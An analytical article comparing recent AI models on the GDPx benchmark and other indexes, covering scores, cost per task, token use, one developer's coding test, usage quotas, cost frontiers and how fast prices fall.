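The Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Some of its nine tests, such as AA-Omniscience, consist mainly of factual questions, which take much less work than a GDPx project. Because the model rereads earlier work at each step, a few extra steps add more to the bill in a long project than in a short one.

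The harnesses also differ, and the effort settings may too. High appears to be Carbon's top setting, since Google introduced "xhigh" with a later Gemini model. Artificial Analysis therefore probably ran both models at full effort, while SemiAnalysis may have run one or both at a lower setting.

### Costs for coding agents

Artificial Analysis also measures the cost of coding tasks, which are closer to GDPx's software engineering domain. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives an average of $12.61 per task for Opus 5.5 at max effort in Claude Code, but no coding cost for Carbon. On the coding index, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Carbon 55, the same three-point gap as in October.

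Carbon's cost per coding task can be roughly estimated from that of Gemini 4 Neon, a later Google model that ran in the same harness, Antigravity CLI. Neon cost $6.86 per coding task. On the Intelligence Index, Carbon cost about 20% more than Neon at standard prices. At the same ratio, Carbon would cost about $8.30 per coding task, or 66% of Opus 5.5's cost, and about $4.10 with the discount. This is only a guess, since the cost gap between the two Gemini models may be different on code than on the index's nine mixed tests.

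### One developer's test on real code

Kan and colleagues had written that it would be interesting to see people's impressions of Carbon after its general release. A developer who blogs as paddo published a detailed account the next day.

paddo (2026), in *Two Hours of Carbon*, took six changes that programmers had already made to a commercial codebase. For each one, the model started from a clean copy of the old code and had to make the change itself. The tests that came with the original change then decided whether the work was correct. Each model had 20 runs at medium effort, with the same instructions.

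| Total for 20 runs | Carbon | Argon | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every test | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| New tests fixed | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| Output tokens | 1.82 million | 1.37 million | 494,000 |
| Cost at November prices | $60.38 | $57.68 | $38.45 |
| Cost at December prices | about $121 | about $115 | $38.45 |

Carbon had the most clean runs of any model paddo had tried, and it never broke a passing test. It also wrote more than any of the others, almost four times as much as Opus 5.5. Carbon was cheaper than Opus 5.5 on GDPx, but in paddo's runs it cost 57% more even at half price. At standard prices it costs about three times as much as Opus 5.5.

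Carbon had four more clean runs than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 cost $2.96 per clean run and Carbon $3.55, or about $7.10 from December. Carbon's extra cost comes to about $5.50 for each additional clean run at the November price and about $21 at the December price. A company that would otherwise pay a programmer to fix the failed change might well accept either figure.

Six changes from one codebase are a very small sample, however. All three of Carbon's failures were on the same change, which every earlier model had also failed, and it led Argon by one run. If the runs were independent and Carbon and Opus 5.5 were equally good, a gap of four or more clean runs would still appear about 27% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because repeated runs on one change tend to have the same result. As paddo acknowledges, the models could rank differently on another codebase.

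Carbon also ran in a different harness, Antigravity CLI, whereas Argon had run in Claude Code. Argon solved one of the changes on all four runs in both harnesses, so paddo doubts that the switch affected the scores. It could still have affected the costs. If Antigravity CLI counts thinking separately from other output, Carbon's 20 runs cost $69 instead of $60, or about $138 at standard prices.

Even so, the difference in token use is too large to dismiss, and it runs opposite to Artificial Analysis's result. Effort settings may be the main reason. In paddo's test, Opus 5.5 wrote about 25,000 output tokens per run at medium effort, compared with 173,000 per task at max effort on the Intelligence Index, about seven times as many. Carbon wrote 91,000 at medium and 123,000 at high, about a third more. The tasks were different, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of effort, but they are consistent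 with Opus 5.5 writing little at medium effort and a lot at max, while Carbon writes a lot at both medium and high.

If that pattern holds more widely, Opus 5.5's $51 cost on GDPx depends heavily on a setting that SemiAnalysis hasn't published. Running Opus 5.5 at the medium setting might cost less than running Carbon, but would probably lower its score. GDPx has only one entry for Opus 5.5, so its chart doesn't show how the 12.0% score would change at a lower setting.

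### Waiting times and quotas

Carbon averaged 30 minutes per fix in paddo's test, with a longest run of 46 minutes. Artificial Analysis measured about 36 minutes per Intelligence Index task. Carbon produces about 57 output tokens per second, so 123,000 tokens take 36 minutes. The model therefore spends nearly all of that time writing, and much of what it writes is presumably thinking that the user never reads. Google says Carbon uses more tokens than Argon to explore a problem, reason about it and check the result.

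The delay hardly matters for a task that runs overnight, but it does matter to a programmer waiting to review a small fix. One user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, whom paddo quotes, found Carbon "completely unusable at the moment" because of the delay.

Subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee, complained instead about Google's limits on how much they can use in a given period. On the $99.99 Ultra plan, paddo ran four sessions at once and used up the quota in about two hours. Thirteen runs had finished, and the other four stopped partway through. The 17 runs had used 8.3 hours of agent time and tokens worth about $50 at the introductory price. The quota reset two hours later, and the remaining runs fitted into the next period. Another Hacker News user reported barely finishing a single project on the same plan.

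People who hit a limit are more likely to post about it than people who don't, so these complaints don't show how common the problem was. The plan was good value compared with paying per token, since two full quota periods provided about as much use as the monthly fee would have bought directly. If Google left the quotas unchanged on 1 December, one period would now provide about as much use as the fee buys directly, because tokens outside the plan now cost twice as much.

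## 26 November 2026: newer models overtake both

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in November, and Kan and colleagues published GDPx scores for them on the 26th. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, 7.3 points above the score that put Opus 5.5 first at launch. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. Carbon, still at 10.9%, fell from second to fifth, just ahead of Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 10.1%.

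Opus 5.5 is now third or fourth. Kan and colleagues call Carbon the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies made the four models ranked above it. They include GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and, if its score is still 12.0%, Opus 5.5. The other is probably GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside Astra.

The table applies the rough error estimate from the launch scores to the new gaps. This estimate assumes that a model's attempts at the same task partly agree. It also treats the models as if they had done separate tasks, which makes the estimated errors somewhat too large.

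| Gap | Size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Opus 5.5 | 7.3 points | about 2.9 |
| Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 4.4 points | about 2.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2 | 2.9 points | about 3.1 |
| Carbon over Neon | 0.8 points | about 2.4 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is probably real, but its lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance. The test can't show which of Carbon and Neon is better.

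GPT-6.2 Astra scored twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 9.6% at launch. Its weaker safety classifiers can't explain most of the gain. If the whole gain had come from cybersecurity, biology and alignment, its scores in those three domains would have had to rise by an average of 36 points.

The new leader is bad at software engineering, as Kan and colleagues note in their subtitle. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on that index than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often in one of the tests. The GDPx average is therefore not a good reason for a software company choosing between Opus 5.5 and Carbon to switch to OpenAI.

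### Why both models left the Pareto frontier

At launch, the frontier of score against cost had three OpenAI models and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. By 26 November it had only OpenAI models and, at the cheapest end, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored only 5.4% at launch, so OpenAI models must have displaced both Opus 5.5 and Carbon.

To displace Carbon, an OpenAI model had to score at least 10.9% for about $16 or less per task. GPT-6.2 Astra could have done this only if it cost less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's $54 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol is more likely to have done it. According to Artificial Analysis, it matches GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, and the same ratio on GDPx would put it at about $8. Carbon's price rise on 1 December moves it further from the frontier.

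GPT-6.2 Astra could have displaced Opus 5.5 through its price cuts alone. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra, and cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. If OpenAI bills new text at the ordinary input price, the illustrative run would cost $40 on GPT-6 Astra and $24 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The same 40% saving on GDPx would reduce GPT-6 Astra's $54 per task to about $32, compared with $51 for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost as much as Opus 5.5 only if it used nearly 60% more tokens than GPT-6 Astra.

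Fable 5.2 placed second but isn't on the frontier either. Only GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, so it must have cost no more per task than Fable 5.2. The two models have the same list prices for input and output.

This frontier is for the average over 11 domains, and each domain has its own frontier. Neon has replaced Carbon as the best model in biology, so a biology laboratory still has a Google model to consider.

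Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern on its own index on 17 November, the day before Neon came out. Most of the models on the cost frontier were from OpenAI, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that index, which puts a model on the frontier whatever its cost.

### The second ranking with partial grading

An OpenAI model also leads the ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment. At launch, Opus 5.5 was probably second in that ranking and Carbon fifth or lower. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have presumably passed both since, so if the older models are still listed, Opus 5.5 is probably fourth or lower and Carbon seventh or lower.

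The switch to partial grading makes these places less certain. Finance and law make up a quarter of the score in this ranking, and although they had barely affected the order before, they could now decide it. For example, suppose two models each average 15% in the other six domains. If both get zero in finance and law, both score 11.3% overall. If partial credit gives one of them 60% in both domains and the other 40%, their overall scores become 26.3% and 21.3%.

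### Neon against Carbon on other tests

Google introduced Neon on 18 November as a cheaper model with "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 points on the Intelligence Index and Carbon 60, the reverse of their order on GDPx. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Neon got its 61 at xhigh effort and only matched Carbon at high effort. If SemiAnalysis ran Neon at high effort, we would expect a near tie from the index scores. Carbon's index score had also risen from 59 to 60 since October, a change as large as its gap to Neon.

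The effort setting can affect scores more than the choice between Neon and Carbon. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI's document test, Artificial Analysis scored Carbon at 28.4% on high effort, and Neon at 33.4% on high but 28.0% on xhigh. Neon's lead over Carbon therefore depended on its effort setting, which the GDPx leaderboard doesn't list.

The two models differ more clearly in cost. At its xhigh level, Neon cost $6.44 per task on the Intelligence Index, 17% less than Carbon at its standard price. At its high level, Neon cost less than half as much as Carbon. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google calls Carbon the more powerful of the two, which matches their order on GDPx.

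The rankings differ far more for GPT-6.2 Astra. It ranks 17th on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, spatial logic and trick questions. The figures in the last column come from *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026).

| Model | GDPx | Intelligence Index | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | about 62 | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | first place | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 59 | 88.4% |
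| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 60 | 92.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% | 61 | 94.4% |

People average 83.7% on SimpleBench, so GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than a typical person on questions designed to trick models that rely on familiar patterns. It wrote only 69 output tokens per question, compared with 2,385 for Neon, and may have lost points by answering too quickly. Short puzzles also test few of the skills an agent needs to design a chip over many steps.

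Carbon's costs on SimpleBench resemble those in paddo's coding test. It wrote about 13 times as many output tokens as Opus 5.5 and, even at half price, cost $16.21 per run, compared with $2.74 for Opus 5.5.

### Is Google clearly behind?

Kan and colleagues conclude that Google is "decisively behind both Anthropic and OpenAI across virtually all frontier domains". They call Neon an impressive improvement but consider it overrated; some users had declared it the best model in the world. They concede that SemiAnalysis was wrong to predict Gemini's demise earlier in the year.

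They think Neon is popular because users whose problems are easy for the best models mainly notice how pleasant a model is to work with. Kan and colleagues agree that OpenAI's new models are extremely unpleasant, and blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also rank highest on other broad tests. They have the top two places on the Intelligence Index and lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, according to Hong.

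"Decisively" is harder to defend. Neon scores about half as high as GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx but 98% as high on the Intelligence Index. Pass-or-fail grading may explain much of the difference. On tasks with ten independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 90% to 95% raises the completion rate from 35% to 60%. Both results could therefore be accurate. The larger gap is the relevant one for a buyer whose work is useful only if it meets every requirement.

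Neon's supporters rely partly on experience. Copes draws on a 32-minute review by the developer Theo, who used Neon nonstop on real projects, for example to debug a slow server and to diagnose a fault in his programming tool. The review is one person's account, without a blind comparison or a fixed set of tasks.

The newer models also have test results from fields that GDPx claims to cover. As coding agents, Neon scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $6.86 for Neon and $15.47 for Fable 5.2. According to AiSeek, Google also reports that Neon leads two tests of legal and tax work. GDPx's main ranking probably wouldn't show such a strength, since nearly every model scored zero in law at launch.

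The coding results suggest another reason for Neon's popularity. Many of the people who post about models are programmers, and SemiAnalysis itself says GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at software engineering. Neon may be better for their work even if Kan and colleagues are right about chip design or trading. A blind trial, in which specialists judged unlabelled results on their own hardest problems, would remove most of the influence of a model's conversational style.

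### How fast a launch ranking ages

The top GDPx score rose from 12.0% to 19.3% in 25 days, an increase more than six times the gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon at launch. Such changes are likely to continue because new models come out so often. Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth new model in seven weeks.

The jump may exaggerate how much the models improved, because choosing tasks that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 failed would have lowered their scores more than those of later models. On the Intelligence Index, scores rose only from about 57 for GPT-6 Astra to about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

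Prices for a given level of performance also fall quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games since 2023. That price fell by an average of 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question in under 18 months. This is the most striking example in the summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

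The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold per year.

The table applies these rates to Opus 5.5's $51 per task over the 25 days between the two GDPx rankings.

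| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall in 25 days | $51 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5-fold | 10% | $46 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10-fold | 15% | $44 |
| Epoch AI, average | 13-fold | 16% | $43 |
| Epoch AI, newly reached level | 75-fold | 26% | $38 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $32 per task, the price of scoring at least 12.0% on GDPx fell by more than a third in that time, faster than any of these rates. But prices fall in steps when new models come out, so a single step is weak evidence of the trend. At Epoch AI's average rate, a price of $51 would fall to Carbon's $16 in five to six months.

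GDPx tasks are also very different from the short questions and games behind much of this evidence. Mira, a reader of the Epoch AI summary, objected that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected its price to fall much more slowly. For example, if an Opus 5.5 attempt costs $51 and an expert's check costs $100, a 13-fold fall in the model's price reduces the total only from $151 to $104, or by 31%.

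Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Carbon's discount shows that a low price can be temporary.
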